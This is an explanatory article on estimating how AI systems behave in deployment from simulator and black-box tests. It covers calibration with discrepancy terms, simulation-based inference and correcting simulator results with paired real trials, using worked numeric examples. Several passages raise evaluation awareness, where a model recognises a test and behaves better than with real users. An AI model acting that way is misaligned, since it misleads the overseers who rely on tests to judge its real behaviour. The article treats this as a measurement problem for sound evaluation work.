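# Estimating how an AI system will behave in use from simulated and black-box tests

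## What is being estimated, and why simulated runs alone cannot settle it

Developers often test an AI system in a simulator before they release it. For example, a robot's control program might pick up virtual objects, or a customer-service agent might talk to a language model that plays the customer. These tests are cheap, fast and safe, and they may be the only evidence about an unreleased system. But developers want to know how the system will behave in deployment, where the users, tools and consequences are real. The simulator matches deployment imperfectly, and the size of the mismatch is usually unknown.

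A simulator is anything that stands in for all or part of deployment during a test. The term covers some quite different things:

- A physics engine calculates how objects move and collide. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use one to test robot policies (a policy is the program that turns camera images into movements). For each real scene they build a virtual copy with matching objects, lighting and starting positions, and run the same policy in it.
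- A video generator can produce the robot's camera images directly. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team fine-tuned its Veo 2 model to predict the next frames from the opening images and the robot's planned poses, so that each movement shapes what the policy sees next.
- A simulated user is a language model with a part to play. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in an airline and a retail setting, the model receives a written goal, such as changing a flight, and plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, reran 165 of these tasks with 451 people in the customer's place.
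- A simulated tool imitates software that an agent calls. *MCP-Persona* (2026) builds such imitations in code, and compares 14 of them with the real tools of Lark, an office suite, on 50 recorded interactions.
- A replayed conversation reuses what real users wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut past ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and let an unreleased model write the next reply, a method that goes by the name Deployment Simulation.

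Many of these simulators are black boxes, meaning evaluators can study them only through their inputs and outputs. For example, nobody can look inside a video generator to find the friction it assigns to a tabletop. The system under test is often a black box too.

### The number at stake

The target quantity is the number describing deployment that evaluators use the test to estimate. Badithela and colleagues estimate a policy's average score over a stated population of real environments. For a chatbot, the target quantity might be the share of replies that deceive the user.

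Evaluators have to decide what they are estimating before they can judge a simulator, because fidelity means how closely simulated results match deployment results for that target. The Veo simulator ranked eight robot policies correctly but predicted success rates that were too low, so its fidelity is good for ranking and poor for absolute rates. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes the gap between two environments from the gap in one policy's performance across them. A policy that is robust to small differences can score the same in a visibly inaccurate simulator as in reality.

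Discrepancy is the difference between a simulator's output and the real outcome under the same conditions. It varies from case to case, and Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025) argue in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* that an average over cases can hide rare but serious errors. They let the user choose which quantity to compare and how to measure distance, and these choices can change the conclusion about the same simulator.

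A misbehaviour rate has a simple structure. Sort all the cases in deployment into situations, and the overall rate is a sum over them:

R = Σ w(s) × r(s)

Here w(s) is the share of deployment that falls in situation s, and r(s) is the system's misbehaviour rate there. A simulator has its own shares, v(s), and its own rates, q(s). The error in its overall rate then splits exactly into two parts:

simulated rate − R = Σ [v(s) − w(s)] × q(s) + Σ w(s) × [q(s) − r(s)]

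The first sum comes from sampling situations in the wrong proportions. The second adds up the discrepancies, weighting each by how common its situation is in deployment.

The split depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the cases. If "angry customer" is one situation and the simulator's angry customers are milder than real ones, the wrong mix of mild and very angry customers within that category will show up as a discrepancy. A new system can also change the share of each situation, because, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out, what users type depends partly on the model's responses and on the interface.

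### Where the error comes from

Sampling noise is the most familiar source of error. The rate measured over a finite number of runs varies around the simulator's true rate, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Some simulators also give different outcomes when evaluators repeat an identical test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that this variation can make the gap between simulation and reality harder to measure but is not the gap itself. More runs reduce sampling noise but not the other sources of error on this list.

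The mix of situations in the test may differ from the mix in deployment, sometimes on purpose, because testers often oversample hard cases. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) correct for this in the usual way, by multiplying each observed failure by the ratio of how often its task occurs in deployment to how often the tester drew it. They require that ratio to be known and bounded. Reweighting cannot account for situations the tester never drew.

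The simulated environment may also respond wrongly. Aljalbout and colleagues list many such errors in physics engines. Real robot links bend under load, friction varies with speed, and a battery's voltage drops when the motors work hard, which weakens the motors; simulators commonly simplify or omit these effects. Simulated software can be wrong too. *MCP-Persona* reports that tools simulated from their documentation alone returned generic error templates instead of the server's specific codes, so a test using them would miss an agent that misreads the real codes. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers are too cooperative and hand over their information too early. Small errors like these can also grow during a run. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that closed loops, where each action changes what the system sees next, amplify any gap between simulation and reality.

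A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may then behave differently than it would with real users.

Last comes the grader: the person, rule or model that decides whether a recorded behaviour counts as success, failure or misbehaviour. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work out the effect for content moderation at Pinterest:

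measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If 0.1% of items are real violations and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the items it flags are not violations. The grader can also miss violations, and its recall is the share of real violations it catches. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines model graders that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in a live transaction agent. It concludes that a reported failure rate of zero from such a grader puts no limit on the true rate unless humans check independently.

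Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by estimating the output of a fixed grading procedure. Williams and colleagues define their rates this way and run the same procedure on simulated and real conversations, so a grader that errs equally on both does less harm to the comparison. But a grader sometimes errs more on one than the other. *Physical AI* describes a robot that pushes a part to the correct depth and scores a success in simulation, though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

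Environment errors, reactions to the test and differences in grading contribute to the second sum of the formula. Simulated runs show only q(s), which combines the effects of all three.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to know how often its customer-service agent misbehaves. In deployment, 90% of cases are routine, and the agent misbehaves in 0.1% of them. The other 10% involve a conflict, such as a customer demanding something company policy forbids, and the agent misbehaves in 2% of those. The true rate across all cases is 0.29%.

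The test team draws half its cases from each situation, to get enough conflict cases to study. The table gives the results for a simulator that reproduces both rates and for a flawed one in which the system misbehaves in only 0.5% of conflict cases, perhaps because the simulated customers give up too easily.

| | Routine cases | Conflict cases | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment | 90% × 0.1% | 10% × 2% | 0.29% |
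| Accurate simulator, half and half | 50% × 0.1% | 50% × 2% | 1.05% |
| Accurate simulator, reweighted | 90% × 0.1% | 10% × 2% | 0.29% |
| Flawed simulator, half and half | 50% × 0.1% | 50% × 0.5% | 0.30% |
| Flawed simulator, reweighted | 90% × 0.1% | 10% × 0.5% | 0.14% |

With the accurate simulator, the unweighted estimate is more than three times too high, and reweighting corrects it completely. With the flawed simulator, reweighting gives 0.14%, less than half the true rate. The flawed simulator's unweighted estimate is almost exactly right, but only by luck, because the wrong mix adds 0.16 percentage points and the discrepancy subtracts 0.15. Williams and colleagues report that their two sources of error can partly cancel in the same way. So a single overall match with reality is weak evidence that a simulator is sound, and correcting only one error can make the estimate worse.

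More runs do not expose the flaw. With 10,000 runs, split evenly, the reweighted estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.22%. With a million, the interval narrows to about 0.13% to 0.15%, which makes the estimate look much more certain. Both intervals exclude the true rate.

Simulated runs alone cannot settle the deployment rate because different real rates are compatible with the same simulated data. If a simulator shows misbehaviour in 0.5% of conflict cases, the real rate could be 0.5%, or it could be 2% and the simulator wrong. The simulator's outputs would have the same distribution either way, so no statistical method that uses only those outputs can distinguish the two possibilities. Statisticians say that the data do not identify the deployment rate.

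*Available Guardrails* (2026) reports a real case of the same contrast, for a classifier that may decline to answer. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the precision of the accepted answers fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting brought it back to 0.935, but the classifier then accepted fewer than half of the requests. When the inputs kept their old distribution and the correct outcomes changed, the weights contained no information that could correct for the change. Fresh labels helped when the change was mild, but the classifier again accepted far fewer requests.

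### Two escapes that fall short

An evaluator without real data might build several simulators and trust the result where they agree. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this on simulated survey respondents. Six language models answered 60 questions as residents of 12 countries, and the paper compared their answers with existing human surveys. Disagreement among the models gave some warning of bad estimates. But 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six, and an error that every simulator shares does not change the differences between them. Part of this shared error could be estimated from human answers in seven of the countries. Subtracting the average error found there cut the mean error in the other five from 0.194 to 0.129 but left disagreement among the models unchanged. These were opinion polls rather than tests of an AI agent, but the same arithmetic applies to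 both.

The other workaround is to show that a simulator matched reality in a similar setting and assume that it also matches in the new one. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this heuristic validation and find it common in behavioural research that replaces human participants with language models. They argue that it cannot rule out systematic bias, because even small errors distort the results when they correlate with the variable under study. They cite a demonstration in which model-written labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals built on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

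So every estimate of a deployment rate needs either real observations or an assumption about the discrepancy between simulation and deployment, and in practice most need some of each. The assumption can be loose. If the company in the example assumed that the simulator is off by at most a factor of four in each situation, its 0.14% would become a range from 0.035% to 0.56%, which contains the true rate. But simulated runs alone cannot justify the factor of four.

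### Five views and three disputes

One group of methods corrects the simulator itself. Evaluators first calibrate the simulator by adjusting its settings until its outputs fit real observations. They then model the remaining error so that the final estimate also includes the uncertainty from it. The result depends on the form they assume for this error.

Badithela and colleagues correct the simulator's average result without changing the simulator. They run a small number of test cases once in reality and once in the simulator, then use the mean difference to adjust the average from a much larger set of simulated runs.

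Deployment Simulation takes its situations from real conversations, which removes much of the mismatch between the mix of situations in tests and the mix in use. Its forecasts still depend on recent conversations resembling future ones and on the replay reproducing the conditions of real use. After release, the developer can check the forecasts against real traffic.

A more modest view is that simulators should be used to rank systems and find faults, not to estimate absolute rates. Engineers can then try to reproduce those faults in reality. The Veo results support this view.

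On the strictest view, nobody should rely on a simulated user or device before comparing it with real ones. Zhou and colleagues give a strong reason for this, because agents in their study succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

These views differ on three questions. One is whether systems recognise a simulation and behave differently as a result. If they do, the discrepancy between simulated and real behaviour depends on the system as well as the simulator, and an old simulator may be less accurate for a better model.

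Rare failures are also hard to estimate, even with a perfect simulator. A failure that occurs once in a million uses will probably not appear in 100,000 runs. Testers can use methods that provoke it more often, but they must then work out how common it is in actual use.

The remaining dispute is about transfer, or whether a result from one setting holds in another. Evaluators always measure a simulator's accuracy with particular systems and users, but the next release will have a new model and often different users.

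## The case for fitting the simulator to real data and modelling its remaining error

Climate scientists, hydrologists and drug researchers have long relied on simulators they know are inaccurate, and statisticians have developed methods for drawing conclusions from them. These methods treat the simulator as a statistical model with some unknown settings and add a term for the error that remains even at the best settings.

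In *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023) distinguish a simulator's unknown settings from the conditions an experimenter already knows. When a robot lifts a cup from a table, the shape of the cup is a known condition and the friction of the table may be an unknown setting. Calibration usually assumes that one "best" value of a setting applies under all conditions, because the setting corresponds to a fixed fact about the world. That assumption suits friction better than it suits the patience of simulated customers, because real customers differ and the setting would have to describe a distribution of patience.

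### Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation

Much of the later work builds on a method from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. Modellers at the time typically adjusted a simulator by trial and error until it fitted the data, then used it as if the fitted settings were correct. Kennedy and O'Hagan wanted predictions that included the remaining uncertainty about the settings and corrected for errors that no setting could remove. They wrote each real observation as:

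z = ρ × η(x, θ) + δ(x) + e

For the company with the customer-service agent, if the conflicts are about forbidden refunds, the terms could mean the following:

- x is the known condition, here the size of the refund.
- z is the misbehaviour rate that the company observes in real disputes of that size.
- θ stands for the unknown settings, such as how many times a customer repeats the demand before giving up.
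- η(x, θ) is the rate in the simulator for that refund size and those settings.
- ρ is a scaling factor. If simulated rates were always a quarter of the real ones, ρ would be 4.
- δ(x) is the discrepancy function, the error that remains after scaling. It can differ from one refund size to another.
- e is noise in the observation, for example because the company has graded only a few hundred disputes.

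Later treatments often leave out ρ and let δ absorb the whole error.

Nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar values. If the simulator's rate is 1.5 percentage points too low for $200 refunds, it is probably too low by a similar amount at $220, but we can infer little from this about its error at $600. Far from the data, a Gaussian process with an average of zero adds no correction, so the prediction returns to the fitted simulator's output with a wide margin of error.

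In this Bayesian analysis, the evaluator starts with a prior distribution, which represents how plausible each setting and each discrepancy curve is before the evaluator sees the data. The evaluator then uses Bayes' rule to update it with the data, which gives a posterior distribution. To predict a new case, the evaluator averages the predictions from all the settings and curves, weighted by their posterior probability. If the simulator is slow, a second Gaussian process, called an emulator, can estimate its output between the runs that the evaluator has time for. The emulator's own error adds to the uncertainty.

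*Bayesian calibration of computer models* (Vaidyanathan, 2014) describes how Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated the method with a radioactive release from the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia in 1993. Their simulator was a standard formula for how wind spreads a plume, with two unknown settings: the amount of material released and the speed at which it settled. They used 10 to 25 ground measurements of radioactive ruthenium to predict the deposits at 670 other places. The equation uses both what physicists know about plumes, which interpolating between so few measurements would have ignored, and local departures from the plume formula, which fitting the formula alone would have missed.

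### Fitting a simulator that can only be run

Bayes' rule requires the likelihood, which is the probability that the simulator would produce the observed data at given settings. For many simulators, nobody can calculate it. *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2019) explains that the calculation would have to add up the probabilities of every hidden sequence of events that could lead to the same output. For example, a simulated customer could reach the same complaint through countless different exchanges. Evaluators can still run the simulator as many times as their computing resources allow, and simulation-based inference uses those runs in place of the calculation.

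The simplest version, approximate Bayesian computation, works as follows:

1. Draw a value for the settings from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with that value.
3. Reduce the simulated data and the real data to the same few summary numbers, and measure the distance between them.
4. Keep the value if the distance is below a chosen tolerance, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat many times. The values that remain approximate the posterior.

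Suppose real customers send six messages on average before they drop a forbidden demand. The evaluator draws many values for persistence, simulates a few hundred conversations with each, and keeps the values that give an average between 5.5 and 6.5. The spread of the remaining values shows how precisely the data determine persistence. Some refinements of this method weight the values and narrow the accepted range in stages.

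A small tolerance rejects nearly all the runs, while a large one makes the answer less precise. Wilkinson and Lanyon point out that the tolerance can also serve as a crude allowance for the simulator's own error. The choice of summaries also matters, because an average of six messages could come from customers who all write six or from an equal mix of customers who write two and customers who write ten. But evaluators cannot compare everything, because the number of runs they need can grow exponentially with the number of quantities compared.

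Neural networks can replace the comparison in steps 3 and 4. The evaluator first runs the simulator at many settings and records each setting with the data it produced. In neural posterior estimation, a network trained on these pairs takes in a dataset and returns a probability distribution over the settings. Another kind of network estimates the likelihood instead. The evaluator can also train a classifier to tell apart data simulated at two different settings, then use a simple formula to convert its output into the ratio of the two likelihoods. The networks can often work with detailed data instead of a few hand-picked summaries. Once trained, they can also analyse a new dataset almost immediately, a property called amortisation. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) cites applications in physics to gravitational waves and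 the structure of the proton.

### Settings of the simulator and traits of the AI system

All these methods estimate something about the simulator. An evaluator might also want to infer a hidden trait of the AI system from its behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive people when it is under pressure. The same algorithms could help, but they would need a model of the AI system in which the trait is an adjustable setting. A simulated test needs no such model because the real system runs inside the simulator, and the unknown settings belong to the customers, tools or surfaces around it.

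The two problems are easy to mix up. Suppose an agent recognises the simulated customers as fake and behaves better with them than with real people. If an evaluator adjusts the customers' persistence until the simulated misbehaviour rate matches the real one, the persistence value will be wrong, because it will also be compensating for the agent's better behaviour with fake customers. It would be safer to fit persistence to the customers' own behaviour, such as the number of messages they send, and leave the remaining gap in misbehaviour to the discrepancy term. This separation is still imperfect, because how long customers persist depends partly on the agent's replies.

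### What happens without an error term

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) used a simple machine to show why the discrepancy term matters. The machine turns effort, x, into work. Their simulator leaves out friction and gives the work as θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some effort to friction, and its output is 0.65x / (1 + x/20). Its true efficiency is 0.65, which it approaches only at very low effort.

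In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) fitted the simulator, without a discrepancy term, to noisy observations of the real machine. The table shows the results for observations spread evenly between x = 0.1 and x = 4.

| Number of observations | Estimate of θ | Standard deviation | Standard deviations below the true 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
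| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | – |

The estimate barely changes as the data accumulate, but its calculated uncertainty keeps shrinking. The predictions are also wrong. At x = 6, the fitted line gives 6 × 0.565 = 3.39, while the real machine produces 3.0.

The estimate also depends on where the observations lie. With unlimited data, it is 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. Such a discrepancy can alert an evaluator to a problem even if they don't know the true value. If small and large refund disputes give very different estimates of customer persistence, either the simulator is wrong or a single persistence setting cannot describe both.

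Adding a Gaussian process for the discrepancy helps with some of these problems. Predictions at x = 1.5, within the range of the data, become accurate and improve with more data. The range of plausible efficiencies becomes much wider and no longer converges on a wrong value, though in O'Hagan's results it still excludes the true value, 0.65. At x = 6 the prediction interval is wide enough to be acceptable, but more observations below x = 4 do not narrow it, and predictions get worse at higher efforts.

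O'Hagan's second example shows that good predictions do not require correct settings. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, and the simulator has the wrong formula for the cooling. Fitting the simulator to only the earliest observations gave a peak temperature of 19.4, while the true peak was 12.2. Fitting it to a longer period that included the peak gave 11.9, but also the worst estimate of the initial heating rate, 12.8 instead of 10.

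### Telling wrong settings from a wrong simulator

The main objection to Kennedy and O'Hagan's method is that data alone cannot separate the settings from the discrepancy. For any value of θ in the simple machine, we can define the discrepancy as the true output minus θx, and the discrepancy and θx then add up to the true output exactly. This works for 0.65, 0.565 and even an absurd value like 2. Unlimited observations between 0 and 4 would reveal the machine's true curve over that range but not how to divide it between θx and δ(x), so the division comes from the prior.

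Whether this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The company's flawed simulator gives a misbehaviour rate of 0.5% in disputes, while the real rate is 2%. Perhaps real customers are more persistent than simulated ones, or perhaps the simulator gets persistence right but omits some other source of pressure on the agent. Either explanation can account for the 2% rate, so the company can predict the rate in similar disputes without choosing between them. It does need to choose if it plans a change that will make customers less persistent, because the two explanations then predict different results. Wilkinson and Lanyon offer a similar rule of thumb, which is that a discrepancy model can correct the predictions, but correcting the inferred settings is much harder.

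They also give an example of a fitted setting with a misleading name. Climate models need a much larger "viscosity" than the real ocean has because they divide the ocean into coarse cells. The large value helps the model work, but it is not a measurement of seawater. A fitted "patience" for simulated customers could likewise be useful for prediction without matching any real group's patience.

One reply to the objection is to use better prior knowledge. Friction cannot reduce the simple machine's output at zero effort, and its effect should grow as effort increases. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan built this knowledge into the prior for δ by setting δ and its slope to zero at x = 0 and requiring the slope to be negative at two higher values of x. With realistic constraints like these, the analysis did recover the true efficiency. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties*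 (2025) takes a similar approach in physics. It bases its error term on qualitative knowledge of where a theory is more or less reliable, and applies the method to a ball-drop experiment and to simulations of heavy-ion collisions.

Less is known about the error in simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues found them too cooperative, which suggests the direction of the error but not its size or how it varies with the refund. Predicting outside the range of the data also requires knowing the discrepancy there, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

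*Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) gives the settings a precise definition. The original method leaves them undefined, which Plumlee argues makes the posterior wider than it needs to be. Plumlee's prior allows only discrepancies that are orthogonal to the simulator's gradient, meaning roughly that a small change in the settings could not reproduce their effect. For the simple machine, this condition requires the average of x × δ(x) over the chosen range to be zero. When that range is 0.1 to 4, only θ = 0.565 satisfies it. This value is the slope of the best-fitting line rather than the machine's physical efficiency, but it may be enough for an evaluator who cares only about prediction.

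Evaluators can also just rule out bad settings, which is called history matching. They discard a setting if the simulator's output differs from the observation by too much, typically more than three standard deviations of the combined measurement noise and simulator error. Suppose the company measures its 2% rate with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and one persistence setting gives 0.5% in the simulator. If the company assumes the simulator is perfect, the gap is 3.75 standard deviations and it discards the setting. If it allows for a simulator error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap shrinks to 2.3 standard deviations and it keeps the setting. The size of this allowance again comes from prior knowledge, but the evaluator has to state it openly.

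### Neural methods under a wrong simulator

Neural networks add a further difficulty because they learn only from simulated data. When the simulator is wrong, the real data may look unlike anything in the network's training. Kelly and Frazier (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, explain that the network then has to extrapolate, which makes its posterior unreliable. Standard Bayesian methods fail less badly. According to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), with enough data they converge on the settings that bring the simulator closest to reality by a standard statistical measure. In the simple machine, for example, they settle on 0.565, which at least describes the best line.

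The review *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) sorts the many proposed remedies into three groups. Some methods choose summaries that leave out the features the simulator gets wrong. For example, an evaluator might fit the simulator to the length of conversations and ignore their tone. Others replace the likelihood with a measure less sensitive to mismatches. The rest add an explicit error model, as Kennedy and O'Hagan did. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) applies that idea to neural networks by learning the error model along with the posterior.

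Kelly and Frazier combine a robust form of neural posterior estimation with training concentrated on simulations that resemble the real observations. In two synthetic examples and one real one, the combination was more stable and more accurate than standard methods. However, *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that many robust methods lose the speed of amortisation because they use the observed data during training or add further error models.

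Robust methods have two limitations. First, Wilkinson and Lanyon find that methods which abandon or adjust the likelihood often work well only when the simulator is nearly right, for instance when the real data contain a few outliers. Second, *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* warns that a wrong simulator does not always produce a visible mismatch, because the real data can still fall well within the range of the simulated data. This happens with the simple machine when observations are few and noisy, because its slightly curved output looks like a straight line with a lower slope.

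### What simulation-based calibration checks

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) presents a test designed to find errors in Bayesian software. The test doesn't address the problem here, because "calibration" in its name means that the stated uncertainties are correct, not that a simulator has been adjusted to fit reality.

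The tester draws a true setting from the prior, simulates a dataset with it, and runs the inference software on that dataset to get, say, 99 draws from the posterior. The tester then counts how many draws fall below the true setting, which gives a rank from 0 to 99. After many repetitions, all the ranks should be equally common if the software works correctly. Too many middle ranks mean that the computed posteriors are too wide on average, too many extreme ranks mean that they are too narrow, and a lopsided pattern means that they are biased. The test needs many repetitions because even correct software will sometimes miss the true setting in a single trial.

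Every dataset in this test comes from the simulator, so within the test the simulator is always correct. The straight-line analysis of the simple machine would pass, because the test would draw an efficiency, generate points along a straight line, and check that the software recovered the slope. The same software would still give 0.565 for the real machine. Talts and colleagues say that the test covers only the computation. A later paper, *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022), adds "checking" to the name to make clear that the procedure measures calibration rather than producing it.

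Evaluators can check the simulator itself by fitting its settings to some of the real observations and seeing how well it predicts the rest. For the simple machine, a fit to efforts below 2 would visibly overshoot the real outputs at efforts near 6. A random split of the data would reveal less, because both halves would cover the same range.

### How far this has gone in testing AI systems

The full method is well established in the physical sciences, but the tests of robots and simulated customers discussed so far use only parts of it. Google DeepMind fitted the Veo video generator to data in the broad sense by fine-tuning it, but this produces one set of network weights rather than a distribution over plausible settings. Badithela and colleagues use paired trials to correct the simulator's average result, and Zhou and colleagues measure the gap between simulated and human customers.

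Physics engines are the most natural place to apply the full method. Cranmer and colleagues say the typical simulator in this field has relatively few settings, which an expert can interpret. Friction, mass and motor strength are settings of this kind. Engineers can often measure them separately, which provides the prior knowledge the method needs.

Simulated people are harder to fit to real data. Economists fit models of many interacting agents, and *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) applies simulation-based inference to them. In those models, a researcher writes the agents' rules and can give each setting a defined role, but a language model that plays a customer has billions of weights and a written prompt. The evaluator can ask for an impatient customer, but the word "impatient" doesn't set a numeric parameter, and changing it may also change the customer's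 politeness or vocabulary.

Lin and colleagues give similar reasons for not fitting the settings of such simulators. People who use a language model as a simulator usually lack its training data, refitting it may cost too much, and the model may be wrong in systematic ways. So they measure the error in its outputs instead. For each survey question, they find the range of true human opinion that is consistent with the available answers, and take the largest distance between that range and the simulated answers. They then use the spread of these distances across many questions to state, for example, an error that 90% of new questions should stay below. The method doesn't require knowing why the simulator is wrong, but it does require several human answers to each question, and its guarantee covers only new questions drawn from the same population as the old ones.

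## The case for correcting a simulator with a small number of real trials

An evaluator who only needs an average, such as a robot's success rate, can treat the simulator as a black box that predicts real results and measure how far off its predictions are, without knowing why they are wrong. The evaluator measures this error with paired trials, which run the same test case in reality and in the simulator. This method needs real trials of the system under test but, unlike Kennedy and O'Hagan's, doesn't need prior knowledge about the shape of the discrepancy.

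### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, presented the general method as a way for scientists to use machine-learning predictions without trusting them. Astronomers, for instance, might have human labels for a few hundred galaxies and a vision model's labels for many thousands. If they treat the model's labels as correct, its biases carry over into the result. If they use only the human labels, they waste most of their information. The method combines the two:

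estimate = mean prediction on the large set + mean of (true value − prediction) on the small set

The second term is called the rectifier. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages and call it the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

Badithela and colleagues apply it to robots in a method they call SureSim. The robot's score in a virtual copy of a scene is the prediction, and its score in the real scene is the true value. The estimate is the mean simulated score plus the mean of (real score minus simulated score) over the scenes scored both ways.

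If the simulator's scores are 0.12 too high on average, the first term will be about 0.12 too high and the second will be about −0.12. These cancel, whatever the size or cause of the simulator's error.

This correction only works if the pairs are a random selection. The evaluator draws scenes at random from the population of interest, simulates all of them, and picks at random which ones to set up for real. The average error on the pairs then equals the average error over the whole population, apart from chance. If engineers pick tidy tables because they are quicker to set up, the pairs will show the simulator's error on tidy tables, and the correction may be wrong for cluttered ones. Random selection also cannot help if the population differs from the scenes the system meets in deployment. The evaluator has to finalize the simulator's settings before using the pairs, because a simulator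 tuned to match those trials will look more accurate than it is.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs 50 paired trials of a robot. The robot succeeds in 30 of the real trials and 36 of the simulated ones, or 60% and 72%. In 1,000 further simulations it succeeds 70% of the time. The estimate of the real success rate is:

0.70 + (0.60 − 0.72) = 0.58

The real trials alone would give 0.60. To see whether the simulations have made the estimate more precise, we need its standard error, which is the typical size of its error due to chance:

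standard error = √[ variance of (real − simulated) / number of pairs + variance of simulated scores / number of further simulations ]

With 1,000 further simulations the second term is tiny, so the standard error of the corrected estimate depends almost entirely on how consistent the simulator's error is from one pair to the next. The totals of 30 and 36 do not determine this. If the two results disagree in 10 pairs, with the robot succeeding only in the simulator in 8 and only in reality in 2, the standard error is about 0.063, compared with 0.069 for the real trials alone. If they disagree in 20 pairs, 13 with success only in the simulator and 7 with success only in reality, the totals are the same but the standard error is about 0.089, and the company would have done better to ignore the simulator. With these totals, the correction reduces the standard error only if 12 or fewer pairs disagree.

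The average bias is the same in both cases. A simulator is useful here if it can predict which test cases will succeed, and one with a large but steady bias can do that very well. Ranking several policies correctly doesn't show that a simulator can do this, because a ranking compares averages.

### Weighting the simulator's contribution

We can write the same estimate in another way, as 0.60 + (0.70 − 0.72). The real trials gave 60%, but the simulator suggests that those 50 test cases were slightly easier than average, so we lower the estimate by 0.02. If the simulator is a poor judge of which cases are easy, it makes sense to apply only part of that adjustment:

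estimate = mean real score + λ × (mean of further simulated scores − mean simulated score on the pairs)

A weight λ of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The estimate stays unbiased for any weight chosen in advance. Statisticians call this technique control variates. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added it to prediction-powered inference and derived the best weight for n pairs and N further simulations:

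λ = N / (N + n) × covariance of real and simulated scores / variance of simulated scores

With this weight, the variance of the estimate is:

(variance of real scores / n) × [1 − ρ² × N / (N + n)]

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores across the pairs. The table applies these formulas to the example.

| Disagreeing pairs | Correlation | Best weight | Standard error, real trials only | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best weight |
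| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.069 |

Weighting removes the loss in the bad case and improves the good one, but the gain is modest. The company would need about 74 real trials to get the same standard error of 0.057 without simulation, so the 1,000 simulations add as much precision as about 24 more real trials. Unlimited simulations would raise the equivalent total only to about 76 real trials, because the correlation limits how much simulation can help.

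The gain can be much larger when the simulator predicts individual cases well. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied control variates to self-driving cars, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. The same driving policy controlled the car in the real and simulated versions. For intersections, the researchers had 138 scenes with both real and simulated results, plus 781 further simulations. On one measure, the distance to the nearest other vehicle, the real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995. Combining them cut the variance of the estimate by 83%, and matching that precision with real driving alone would have taken 807 scenes. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs and 423 further simulations, the variance fell by 70% to 74%.

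Luo and colleagues got a very different result with a four-legged robot. They measured how closely it followed commands to move at a given speed, using 200 pairs and 400 further simulations. The correlation was only 0.07, and the variance hardly changed. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the pairs used for training could no longer contribute to the estimate, so the net reduction in variance was only about 6%.

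### The cost of choosing the weight

With large samples, the method in *PPI++* always improves on the real data alone, but evaluators need it most when they have few real trials. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines small samples, where the evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same few pairs, and errors in the weight add noise to the result. For normally distributed data and unlimited simulations, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2).

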